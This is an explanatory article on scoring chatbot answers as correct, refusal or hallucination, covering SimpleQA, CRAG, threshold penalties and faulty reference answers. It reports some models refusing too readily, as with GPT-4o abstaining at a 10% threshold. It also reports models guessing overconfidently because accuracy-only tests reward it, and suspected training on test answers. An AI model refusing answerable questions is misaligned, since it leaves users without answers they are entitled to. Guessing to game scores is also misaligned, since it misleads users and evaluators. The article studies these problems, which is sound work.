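# Scoring Chatbot Answers Against Ground Truth as Correct, Refusal or Hallucination

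## What the three grades mean and where they came from

Chatbots run on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next and can state a falsehood as fluently as a fact. To measure how reliable a model is on facts, evaluators ask it questions whose answers they already know. They grade each reply by comparing it with the known answer, called the reference answer, ground truth or gold answer. Older tests had two grades, correct and wrong. Many tests since 2023 add a third, non-answer, for replies that commit to nothing, such as a refusal or "I don't know". Researchers often call the wrong answers hallucinations, though the word has other meanings in the field.

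OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released SimpleQA, a widely copied test of this kind with 4,326 short factual questions, in October 2024. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) illustrate its grades by marking seven possible replies to the question of which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's football World Cup. The reference answer is Wout Weghorst.

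| Reply | Names Weghorst? | Contradicts the reference answer? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wout Weghorst" | yes | no | correct |
| "Wout Weghorst scored at 83' and 90+11' in that game" | yes | no | correct |
| "Virgil van Dijk" | no | yes | wrong |
| "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" | yes | yes | wrong |
| "Wout Weghorst and I think van Dijk scored, but I am not totally sure" | yes | yes, with a hedge | wrong |
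| "I don't know the answer to that question" | no | no | non-answer |
| Advice to look the scorer up online | no | no | non-answer |

SimpleQA's own labels are "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted", and their definitions depend only on the two middle columns. A correct reply "fully contains the reference answer" and does not contradict it. An incorrect reply contradicts it "in any way, even if the contradiction is hedged". A "not attempted" reply leaves out some or all of the reference answer but does not contradict it. Because any contradiction rules out the other two labels, the reply that names both players is graded incorrect even though it includes Weghorst.

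The hedged reply is the debatable one, because it names Weghorst first and openly expresses doubt about van Dijk. A lenient teacher might mark it correct. SimpleQA's grader, a language model working from a written prompt, should mark it incorrect, because the prompt lists "it is possible that" and "although i'm not sure, i think" as phrases that leave a false statement incorrect. Hedging doesn't change the grade of a correct answer either, so a reply that names both of Barack Obama's daughters and then admits to being unsure still counts as correct.

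If "I think" turned a wrong answer into a non-answer, a model could put those words before every guess and never be marked wrong. But the rule loses information by grading hedged and unhedged answers alike. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) holds that "X is true" and "X is likely true" are different claims and that an evaluation should keep them apart. It leaves the second claim out of the count unless it comes with something testable, such as a probability of 70%.

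Grading by contradiction works because the questions are narrow. Wei and colleagues wanted each question to have a single, indisputable answer that would not change with time. For example, a question writer had to ask in which city or at which company Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "where" could mean either. A second person then answered each question independently, and the question was kept only if the two answers agreed. With one short answer to look for, a contradiction is usually easy to spot. A long reply may contain dozens of claims that each need checking. Wei and colleagues leave open whether a model that does well on short answers also does well on long ones.

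The model usually has no web search. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), which announced the test, reports results for models without browsing. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) named this arrangement closed-book question answering, after exams that students take without notes. Most earlier question-answering systems had either received a document containing the answer or searched for one. Roberts and colleagues gave their models, versions of Google's T5, only the question. A correct answer therefore had to come from the model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, or from a good guess. With search turned on, the same question would mostly test searching and reading.

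### From string matching to three grades

Closed-book tests took their scoring from reading comprehension tests. *TriviaQA* (2017) collected questions written by trivia enthusiasts and *Natural Questions* (2019) collected real web queries, and both came with documents for the system to read. The scoring program put the reply and the reference answer into lower case, removed articles and punctuation, and checked whether the two strings were identical. *TriviaQA* also accepted any alias that Wikipedia gives for the answer and reported a second score based on overlapping words.

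String matching can mark a correct answer wrong because it is phrased differently from the reference answer. Roberts and colleagues checked 150 replies to Natural Questions that the program had marked wrong and found that only 62% were wrong. Twenty differed from the reference answer only in phrasing, including one that gave the actress Kate Mulgrew's full name, Katherine Kiernan Maria Mulgrew. Another 20 were correct answers missing from the key. The remaining 17 were replies to questions that couldn't be answered without knowing the date or the source article. After correcting for these problems, they put accuracy at 57.8%, compared with raw scores of around 35% for their best models.

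String matching also had no separate grade for a non-answer. "I don't know" matches no reference answer, so it received the same score as an invented name. Roberts and colleagues remarked that their model produced realistic-looking answers when it was unsure, but no one could tell from the scores how often it did so.

Chatbots that sometimes admitted ignorance made this gap harder to overlook. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Head-to-Tail*, drew about 18,000 questions from databases of films, books, academic publications and general facts. They told each model to reply "unsure" when it lacked confidence, because they wanted to approximate what the model confidently knows. They then reported three percentages of all questions, adding up to 100:

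- accuracy, the share with a correct answer;
- hallucination rate, the share with a wrong or partly wrong answer;
- missing rate, the share with "unsure" or an empty reply.

Grading answers only as correct or not correct would have made ChatGPT and LLaMA 33B, an early model from Meta, look nearly equal, since their accuracy was 20.3% and 18.2%. But ChatGPT gave wrong answers to 14.1% of the questions, while LLaMA gave wrong answers to 80.0%.

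*CRAG* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a later benchmark whose larger team included all five *Head-to-Tail* researchers, scored wrong answers below missing ones. Human graders labeled replies perfect, acceptable, missing or incorrect, worth 1, 0.5, 0 and −1 points. The automatic version merged the top two labels and scored 1, 0 and −1. Unlike a closed-book test, *CRAG* lets systems use up to 50 web pages per question, so a wrong answer can come from misreading a page as easily as from faulty recall.

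*CRAG* and SimpleQA also draw the line between grades differently. *CRAG*'s definition of "incorrect" includes irrelevant information, so it would cover a reply to the football question that only described the penalty shoot-out. The same reply would be "not attempted" under SimpleQA's definition, because nothing in it contradicts the correct answer, Weghorst. *KERAG* (2025), which presents a system that looks up information before answering, also applies *CRAG*'s definitions to the older *Head-to-Tail* questions.

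SimpleQA's grades were therefore mostly familiar, and *CRAG* had already used language models to sort replies into three groups. OpenAI added harder questions and a grading prompt that anyone could copy, with worked examples for each grade. TriviaQA and Natural Questions had become too easy for leading models, so SimpleQA kept a question only if at least one of four replies from OpenAI models got it wrong.

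Researchers were still copying the grading prompt in late 2026. *MEMENTO* (2026), on agents that work through long texts, reproduces it almost word for word, including the rule that "Michelle" is acceptable when the last name can be presumed. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a small OpenAI model, gpt-5-nano, a condensed version that keeps the example about Obama's daughters. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) uses a version by Kalai and colleagues unchanged and counts "not attempted" as abstention. The grader therefore identifies abstentions by judging what a reply contains, whereas *Head-to-Tail* counted them by whether the model produced the word "unsure" or nothing at all.

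Some papers that adopt SimpleQA's grades change them. *AraDynFact* (2026), a test of factual knowledge in Arabic, uses the SimpleQA prompt and its three labels, but describes replies that give only part of the reference facts as incorrect. SimpleQA's written definition treats an incomplete reply as a non-answer if it contradicts nothing in the reference. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) adds a fourth grade, "partial answer", for replies that are accurate but at the wrong level of detail. The shares of "incorrect" answers in two papers may therefore not measure the same thing, even if both cite SimpleQA.

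### What "hallucination" refers to

In a three-grade test, a hallucination is an answer that contradicts the reference answer. This sense of the word is fairly recent. Liu and colleagues trace the term to machine translation research, where a 2019 paper used it for translations unrelated to the source text.

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) applies a closely related idea to summaries. It counts any part of a summary that the source document does not support as a hallucination, even if it is true. One example is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. A generated summary placed the election in 2016, which is correct but not stated in the article, so "2016" is a hallucination. The BBC journalist's own summary also includes the year, and it counts as a hallucination there too. In the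 machine-generated summaries, more than 90% of the hallucinations that added information from outside the article were wrong.

Another definition of hallucination compares the model's output with its training data. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination as output inconsistent with the training data or with what the user supplied. A false answer that agrees with the training data is therefore a factual error, not a hallucination. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) studies a training method that adds noise to limit what a model can learn from any single text. Because the paper examines which facts the model still learns, it defines a hallucination as any claim that the training data do not support, even if the claim is true.

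These senses often give the same verdict, since an invented name usually counts as a hallucination in all of them, but they can differ even in simple cases. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, London. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher on summarisation might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher on question answering might not, because it is true.

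The definitions also disagree on the football question. Suppose a model's training data include a mistaken match report crediting van Dijk with the goal, and the model answers "Virgil van Dijk". The reply contradicts the reference answer, so it is a hallucination in the question-answering sense, but not in the sense of Bang and colleagues, because the model has repeated what it learned. Now suppose the training data never mention the scorer and the model happens to guess Weghorst. The reply would get the grade "correct" on SimpleQA, but it is a hallucination under the definition of Ramesh and colleagues.

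The question-answering sense is much easier to apply, because the grader needs only the question, the reply and the reference answer. Applying the training-data sense requires knowing what the model was trained on, and for many models outsiders don't know. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. They class SimpleQA as a test of factuality because it measures answers against a standard outside the model, but they think it could be adapted to test for hallucination. The changes include keeping only questions whose answers are arguably in the training data, and counting refusals as a separate fault, "false refusal", because a model trained on the answer should be able to give it.

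## Why a refusal is counted apart from a wrong answer

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that scoring "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer rewards guessing, as well as hiding differences between models. Because developers want their models to do well on tests, they argue, this scoring helps hallucinations persist. Most of the team worked at OpenAI. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version published in *Nature*, adds an experiment with four leading models.

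### How accuracy-only tests reward guessing

The scoring rule gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or a non-answer. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's summary for general readers, uses the example of a model asked for a birthday it doesn't know. A guess of "September 10" has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point, whereas "I don't know" has none. Over thousands of such questions, a model that always guesses should score slightly higher than one that admits ignorance.

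Kalai and colleagues prove that, for any question and whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, the best guess never has a lower expected score than abstaining, and it usually has a higher one. If the question has a right answer, at least one possible reply has some chance of matching it, and that reply's expected score (its average over many such cases) equals that chance. Abstaining has an expected score of zero. If the question has no right answer, guessing and abstaining tie. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because the model must still either guess or abstain when a search turns up nothing convincing.

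The argument also depends on most influential tests using this kind of scoring. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards, covering science, mathematics, programming and other skills, gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest that an admission of ignorance might get 3 or 4 points, and a fair reply containing hallucinations 5 or 6. Kalai and colleagues note that even for SimpleQA, the accuracy figure often appears alone as the headline result.

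The last premise, that developers choose data, training methods and finished models by these scores, has less support. Kalai and colleagues state it as general practice, which is plausible, but their experiment shows only what a developer guided by accuracy would do. They tried a simple safeguard on SimpleQA, in which the model answers each question twice, checks whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from roughly 28% of questions to 9%, but it also cut accuracy from 71% to 61%. Accuracy fell for the other three models too, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would leave the safeguard out.

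Accuracy doesn't always guide developers, though, and OpenAI's own models are an example. Kalai and colleagues compared GPT-5-mini with the older o4-mini on SimpleQA, first with the question alone and then with an instruction never to abstain.

| Model | Instruction | Correct | Wrong | Non-answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | none | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | none | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
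| o4-mini | never abstain | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | never abstain | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

With no instruction, o4-mini scored 4.6 points higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy, even though it answered more than three times as many questions wrong. When neither model could abstain, GPT-5-mini scored higher. Its accuracy had been lower because it guessed less, not because it was less able to answer the questions. OpenAI released it anyway, so a developer can evidently resist the pressure to maximize accuracy scores.

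### Working out the penalty

If the problem is that wrong answers aren't penalized, the obvious remedy is to penalize them. Kalai and colleagues base the penalty on a threshold, t, and a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above t. A correct answer earns 1 point, a non-answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

Let p be the chance that the model's answer is right. Answering then earns, on average,

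p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Abstaining scores 0, so answering has a higher expected score only when this expression is above 0. Multiplying by (1 − t) and rearranging gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. Expanding both sides and cancelling pt leaves p > t.

At t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering. With a 70% chance it can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, and should say that it doesn't know. At exactly 75% it makes no difference. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, apparently by mistake. A penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile from about 67%.)

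The same formula gives a penalty of 1 at t = 0.5 and 9 at t = 0.9. *CRAG*'s automatic scores of 1, 0 and −1 therefore favour answering whenever the model is more likely right than wrong. So does the "net score" that Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4.6, which also subtracts a point for each wrong answer.

In the 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues mostly describe the rule as a reward. A correct answer earns 1, a non-answer earns t and a wrong answer earns 0. If p is the probability that an answer is correct, answering earns p on average and abstaining earns t, so answering is better when p > t. Subtracting t from all three scores and then dividing by (1 − t) gives 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t), the scores in the penalty version. At any given threshold, the same decisions are therefore best under both versions, and both rank models in the same order.

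Some examiners have for decades penalised wrong answers or given partial credit for blanks. Kalai and colleagues cite India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams and earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE. Candidates know the rule before they start, but prompts for language models usually leave it out, even on tests that penalise errors, because evaluators apply the penalty afterwards. The newer part of the proposal is to state the rule in the prompt, which the 2026 paper calls an open rubric, on mainstream benchmarks as well as specialised hallucination tests.

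### Chow's reject rule

The threshold goes back to C. K. Chow's work on recognition systems, which sort an input such as a written character into one of several classes. *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (2025) cites two of Chow's papers, one from 1957 on character recognition and a better-known one from 1970 on the trade-off between errors and rejections. Kalai and colleagues credit the 1970 paper with the classic approach of penalising errors to control abstention.

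*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the rule in its modern form. The penalty is 0 for a correct classification, 1 for a wrong one, and an amount c between them for rejecting the input. The best policy is to reject when the most probable class has a probability of 1 − c or less, and otherwise to choose that class. This is the threshold rule with t = 1 − c. Subtracting each of Chow's penalties from 1 gives exactly the 2026 scores of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for a rejection.

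To apply the rule, a chatbot needs to know only whether its chance of being right is above the threshold. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls exact knowledge of these probabilities impossible in practice, but the decision doesn't require it. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) takes the case c = 0.2, where the threshold is 0.8. A system that knows its probability is above 0.8 can answer without finding out whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. It may still be hard to tell which side of the threshold a question falls on when the probability is close to it.

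### Objections to the penalty

The scheme is based on the assumption that a non-answer does less harm than an error. Kalai and colleagues take this ranking from OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published guidelines for how its models should behave. The ranking is a judgment about what users need, but someone who is brainstorming, or who plans to check the answer anyway, may prefer a guess to no answer. Errors also vary in severity. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym is less harmful than inventing an elevator's capacity limit, and that their three categories don't capture such differences.

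They reply that the penalty for a wrong answer can vary, and can be zero where a best guess is welcome. That seems enough to defend the argument, which only requires that a wrong answer be worse than a refusal in some uses. Accuracy scores the two the same in every case. Counting them separately lets readers apply a penalty that suits their use, which they can't do with a single accuracy figure because it doesn't show how many answers were wrong and how many were refusals.

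Choosing the threshold t is harder. Kalai and colleagues say the ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm in real use, which depends on the problem, the application and the users. They don't expect developers to agree on one hidden value. If the prompt states the threshold, however, grading is objective even when the value is arbitrary or random, and one model could in principle be best at every threshold.

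How much the choice of threshold matters depends on the models. On the counts in the table above, when the prompt doesn't forbid abstaining, GPT-5-mini outscores o4-mini at any threshold above about 8%, so people with very different views about harm would still rank the two the same way. For Gemini 3 Pro, the safeguard of comparing two answers raises the score only above a threshold of roughly 34%, so readers could reasonably disagree about using it, depending on how harmful they think errors are.

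Stating the threshold t also makes the test less like ordinary use. As Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, people rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before answering. A model might follow every stated threshold and still misjudge how careful to be with an ordinary question about medicine or train times. Testing that would require questions with no stated threshold and penalties matched to each context, which would bring back the problem of judging harm.

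A third objection is that a lenient score for non-answers might encourage needless refusal. A model that never answers scores 0 under the penalty rule, which can look good beside a negative score. But needless refusals still lower a model's expected score. At t = 0.75, a model that declines a question it has a 95% chance of getting right loses an average of 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.8 points compared with answering.

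GPT-5-mini's refusals look mostly justified by this standard. When Kalai and colleagues told it never to abstain, the share of correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by 55.9. Only about one in eleven of the added answers was right, far too few to justify answering at a threshold of 50%. Some other models refuse too readily. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* cites work by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a stated threshold of only 10%.

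At high confidence thresholds, even justified caution loses many correct answers for each error it prevents. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes Chow's finding that additional rejections remove fewer and fewer errors. A system that judges its chances accurately first declines the questions it would probably get wrong. When its threshold reaches 90%, the next ten questions it declines would have produced about one wrong answer and nine correct ones. A score for non-answers should therefore be reported with coverage, so that readers can see how many questions the model declined.

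### Whether models follow a stated threshold

A model can benefit from knowing the rule only if it acts on it. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (November 2026), the independent researcher Dongsun Moon tested whether models do. The main experiment used 12 models from four openly available families with 3 to 8 billion parameters, with each family tested at three stages of training after pretraining. Every model answered the same 500 short questions, half from *TriviaQA* and half from PopQA, which ranges from popular subjects to obscure ones.

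Moon's basic prompt contained the question and the 2026 rule, which gave the probability below which the model should abstain and the credit it would earn for abstaining. A second version added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." Moon also tried both versions without any scoring rule. The table gives the mean abstention rates.

| Prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
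|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a confidence threshold of t = 0.75, the added line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. The threshold itself had little effect. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, even though the rule required more confidence at the higher threshold.

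The models seem to have responded mostly to the wording, so the 91% alone is weak evidence that they know their limits and stay within them. A model applying the rule would have answered more questions when it needed only a 50% chance of being right. Mentioning abstention had a large effect even with no rule to apply, and at t = 0.75, two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%.

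One defense of the models is that abstention was already 93% at t = 0.5, so it had little room to rise. Moon answers that it didn't rise without the added line either, where there was plenty of room. Four other models abstained on 38% to 66% of questions with the line, and their rates rose by no more than 3.4 points between the lowest and highest thresholds.

The other defence is that the models may have thought nearly all their answers were less than 50% likely to be right, in which case abstaining at every threshold would follow the rule. Moon grants that this explanation mostly fits the results with the added line. It fits the results without the line less well, because models declined at one threshold and then answered at a higher one on an average of 13.5% of questions. A model with fixed beliefs that followed the rule would never do this, though Moon allows that stating a threshold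 might change the beliefs, or that some decisions might be noisy.

With the added line, the models gave few answers, but 81% to 84% of them were right, compared with 47% when they had to answer everything. This higher accuracy shows that the models were somewhat able to distinguish questions they could answer from ones they couldn't. The abstention rate alone doesn't show this, because it would have been the same if they had picked which questions to answer at random.

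The models also abstained far more than they needed to. Moon had each model answer every question, then asked it separately whether each answer was correct and used the response to measure its confidence. After adjusting that measure against graded answers, Moon kept only the answers with more than a 50% estimated chance of being right. This left answers to 46% of the questions, and 71% of those answers were correct. Under the "I abstain" line, the same models had answered 7% of the questions at that threshold. But the adjustment doesn't always carry over to new questions. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and used it on PopQA at t = 0.75, the result was worse than always abstaining.

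Besides judging their own accuracy poorly, models may also have trouble applying the threshold for answering. In another test, Moon showed the models one of their own answers, told them the probability that it was correct, and asked whether they would give it or abstain. The average score was 0.037, on a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it. Some models gave their own estimate about as much weight as the stated probability, so the test doesn't fully isolate their ability to apply the rule. The models scored somewhat higher, 0.182, when the prompt described a quiz without an actual question or answer.

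Moon's evidence comes from open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, most of them at the small end, answering short factual questions. The four models in the case study by Kalai and colleagues were much closer to the frontier in early 2026, and they did respond to the threshold t, abstaining more as it rose in all cases but one. But their average SimpleQA scores at the higher thresholds were still poor under the penalty rule, where always abstaining scores 0.

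| Model | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.18 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.22 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

A score below 0 means that a model's accuracy on the questions it attempted was below the threshold. At t = 0.75, each model got fewer than three in four of its attempted answers right, although the prompt had told it to abstain if its chance of being right was below 75%. Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but still not often enough.

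At t = 0.5, telling the models how their answers would count still raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Comparing two answers as a safeguard improved all four models' scores at every stated threshold. It even improved accuracy at t = 0, where Kalai and colleagues had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

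## Preparing the questions, reference answers and prompt

The scores so far depend on each question having one answer and on the reference answer being right. Test builders need several rounds of checking to get close to meeting both conditions, and some faulty questions still get through. Test builders also choose which questions to keep and what to tell the model before it answers, and these choices can change the counts by far more than the faulty questions do.

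### Writing and checking a question

For SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues had human annotators, whom they call AI trainers, write each question and its reference answer. Trainers had to specify the scope of the answer in the question. For example, they had to write "which city" instead of "where" in a question about the Obamas, and "what year" or "what date" instead of "when".

The answer also had to stay the same over time. Meredith's partner in the television series *Grey's Anatomy* depends on the season, so the trainer had to specify a season, such as Season 13. Trainers could not just add "as of 2023", because Wei and colleagues thought this would make the questions contrived. The answer had to be available by the end of 2023, so that models trained on later text would have no advantage.

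The first trainer then linked to a web page that supported the answer. Wei and colleagues used ChatGPT to check for problems such as missing units or multiple answers, and sent faulty questions back for revision. A second trainer then answered each question without seeing the first answer, and judged whether the question had a single, lasting answer. Wei and colleagues dropped any question this trainer had doubts about. The trainers' links also had to include at least two different websites.

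Two websites aren't always independent sources, though. Wikipedia is a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions, and the other website may have copied its facts from there. Both trainers could then find the same mistake and agree on it.

Language models can do much of this work. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, had GPT-5 write, filter and revise 6,000 questions from authoritative sources in fields such as law, health and software. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) includes examples of the revisions. "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the revised question asks for the Privy Council case decided in 2020. This method makes it easy to add new subjects, but Jackson and colleagues warn that the wording may favor GPT-5 and related models. The method also misses some faults, and Artificial Analysis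 (2026) still had ambiguous and erroneous questions to revise when it updated the test in October 2026.

### How many faults remained in SimpleQA

To estimate how many faults remained, Wei and colleagues gave a third trainer 1,000 randomly chosen questions from the finished set. The automatic grader marked 94.4% of this trainer's answers correct, and they examined the other 56 by hand.

| Reason for the mismatch | Answers |
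|---|---|
| The grader rejected a correct answer | 15 |
| The trainer's answer was incomplete, for example a year without the month | 7 |
| The trainer contradicted the source they had cited | 6 |
| The question or reference answer was faulty | 28 |

The 28 faults are 2.8% of the sample, which Wei and colleagues round to an error rate of about 3%. With 1,000 questions, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 2% to 4%.

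Many faults were in the questions rather than the answers. Ambiguity was common, as when a question about the distance between two cities didn't specify driving or flying. Some questions had more than one right answer. John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, for instance, appeared at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015. In other cases reputable sources disagreed, as History.com and Wikipedia do about when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve.

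The 3% figure could be too low. Wei and colleagues examined only the mismatches, so they had to assume that the grader never accepted a wrong answer. The audit would also miss any question on which all three trainers relied on the same mistaken source.

### From 4,326 questions to 1,000

A year later, Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google cut the test to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified* (2025). They tracked how each step changed the F1 score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's leading model. F1 combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on attempted ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted nearly every question, so its F1 is almost the same as its accuracy on all questions.

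| Step | Questions left | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Start with the original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Allow only one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove questions with very similar meaning or wording | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Respect publishers' limits on AI companies' use of their sites | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Remove non-numeric questions with conflicting sources | 1,117 | 56.1 |
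| Remove numeric questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Give numeric answers an acceptable range | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Remove questions that all the leading models answered correctly | 1,000 | 55.6 |

Most of the questions that Haas and colleagues removed had sound reference answers. The original set had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, for example. Whether a model knew those dates could change its score by almost three points on the basis of one narrow subject.

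Haas and colleagues removed only 145 questions for conflicting sources, but that was 12% of the 1,218 questions left when they checked for conflicts, and about four times the error rate that Wei and colleagues had estimated. The two figures measure different things, since Haas and colleagues used models with web search to look for disagreement between sources, which can exist even if the reference answer is right. Still, 12% suggests that a third trainer's answers did not reveal some doubtful questions.

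The numeric ranges replaced a rule in SimpleQA's grading prompt requiring numbers to match the reference answer to its last significant figure. Under that rule, a reply that 2,111,532 people visited Edinburgh Castle in 2018 counted as wrong because the reference answer was 2,111,578. Haas and colleagues kept exact matching for identifiers and for counts up to 50, but allowed a margin of about 1% for most medium-sized quantities and about 5% for those above roughly 10,000.

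This step alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 from 56.5 to 58.4, equivalent to about 20 replies changing from wrong to correct. The questions and the model were the same, so a reader comparing the two scores might credit the model with an improvement that came entirely from the grading.

Some of the ranges are generous. The castle question asks for the exact number of visitors, yet a reply can now be off by 100,000 and still count as correct. A reply of 8,333 UN Volunteers in 2019 also counts, although the reference answer is 8,282. This seems reasonable for testing whether a model knows roughly how large something is, but less so for testing whether it has learned a particular figure.

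### What faulty reference answers do to the score

Suppose 3% of the reference answers are wrong and a model answers every question correctly. The grader will mark about 3% of the model's answers as hallucinations, so its measured accuracy will be about 97%.

More generally, let e be the share of faulty reference answers and w the share of questions that the model really gets wrong. Assume that it answers everything, that its errors are equally common on sound and faulty questions, and that it never happens to give the faulty reference answer. The share marked wrong is then

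w + e(1 − w).

The table applies this formula with e = 3%.

| Really wrong | Marked wrong | Share of the answers marked wrong that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 41.8% | 4% |
| 10% | 12.7% | 21% |
| 2% | 4.9% | 60% |
| 0% | 3.0% | 100% |

Faulty reference answers hardly mattered in the tests Wei and colleagues ran in 2024, where the best model got 42.7% of the questions right. They matter much more for a model that makes few errors. If 3% of the reference answers are faulty, a model that is really wrong on 1% of questions will have about 4% of its replies marked wrong, and one that is wrong on 2% will have about 5%. These scores hide the fact that the first model makes half as many errors. Faulty answers have less effect on a model that often refuses. At the same 3% fault rate, a model that declines half the questions, whether or not their reference answers are faulty, loses only about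 1.5 points.

A model can also match a faulty reference answer, perhaps because it learned from the same mistaken web page as the trainers, and the grader then marks a falsehood correct. For a different task, detecting when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished talking, *TamilEOT* (2026) estimates that 97.1% of its labels are right and notes that accuracy much above that would mean agreeing with the labelers' errors. By the same reasoning, a SimpleQA score of 99% would be a warning sign. The model may have seen the test's answers in training, as the research group Epoch AI suspects of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Instruct on SimpleQA Verified.

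Some tests have much worse reference answers than SimpleQA. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes an automated audit that flagged 279 of the 1,047 reference answers (26.6%) in MedCalc, a test of medical calculations, as likely errors. If all 279 are wrong, a flawless model would score only about 73%. For questions with no valid answer, the paper suggests changing the reference answer to "N/A", which would give credit for abstaining, and telling models that abstaining is sometimes correct.

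Errors also spread when researchers build new benchmarks from old ones. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found errors from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in later benchmarks, sometimes across many generated variants.

### Questions kept because models failed them

SimpleQA's trainers discarded questions that four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, all answered correctly, so the error rates also don't carry over to ordinary use. GPT-4o got 60.8% of SimpleQA questions wrong, but its error rate on the questions people usually ask could be far lower.

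Removing easy questions can lower scores even when the models haven't changed. In the last step of building SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues removed 73 questions that a group of leading models had all answered correctly, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 fell from 58.4 to 55.6. That is almost exactly the drop expected if Gemini 2.5 Pro had also answered all 73 correctly. Artificial Analysis likewise dropped questions that had become too easy in its October 2026 update, and scores fell by an average of 2 points on a scale from −100 to 100. It notes in its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results that the decline "reflects the dataset change, not model regression".

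Selecting questions can also be unfair to the models used to select them. At several steps, Haas and colleagues favored questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all got wrong. GPT-4o then scored 3.5 points lower on the new test than on the old one. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, close relatives of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, lost 4.0 and 4.4 points, while the average across all 13 models hardly changed. The selection may explain part of these losses. Wei and colleagues had the same concern about SimpleQA, so they tested Claude models on it. The best got only 28.9% right, so the questions were hard for Anthropic's models as well as OpenAI's.

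Keeping only the questions that models fail also selects for faulty reference answers, because a model that answers one of these questions correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 300 of 10,000 draft questions have faulty reference answers, and a model fails those 300 along with 2,700 sound questions. Keeping only the failures raises the share of faulty questions from 3% to 10%. If several models must fail each question and only 1,000 questions remain, including all 300 faulty ones, the share rises to 30%.

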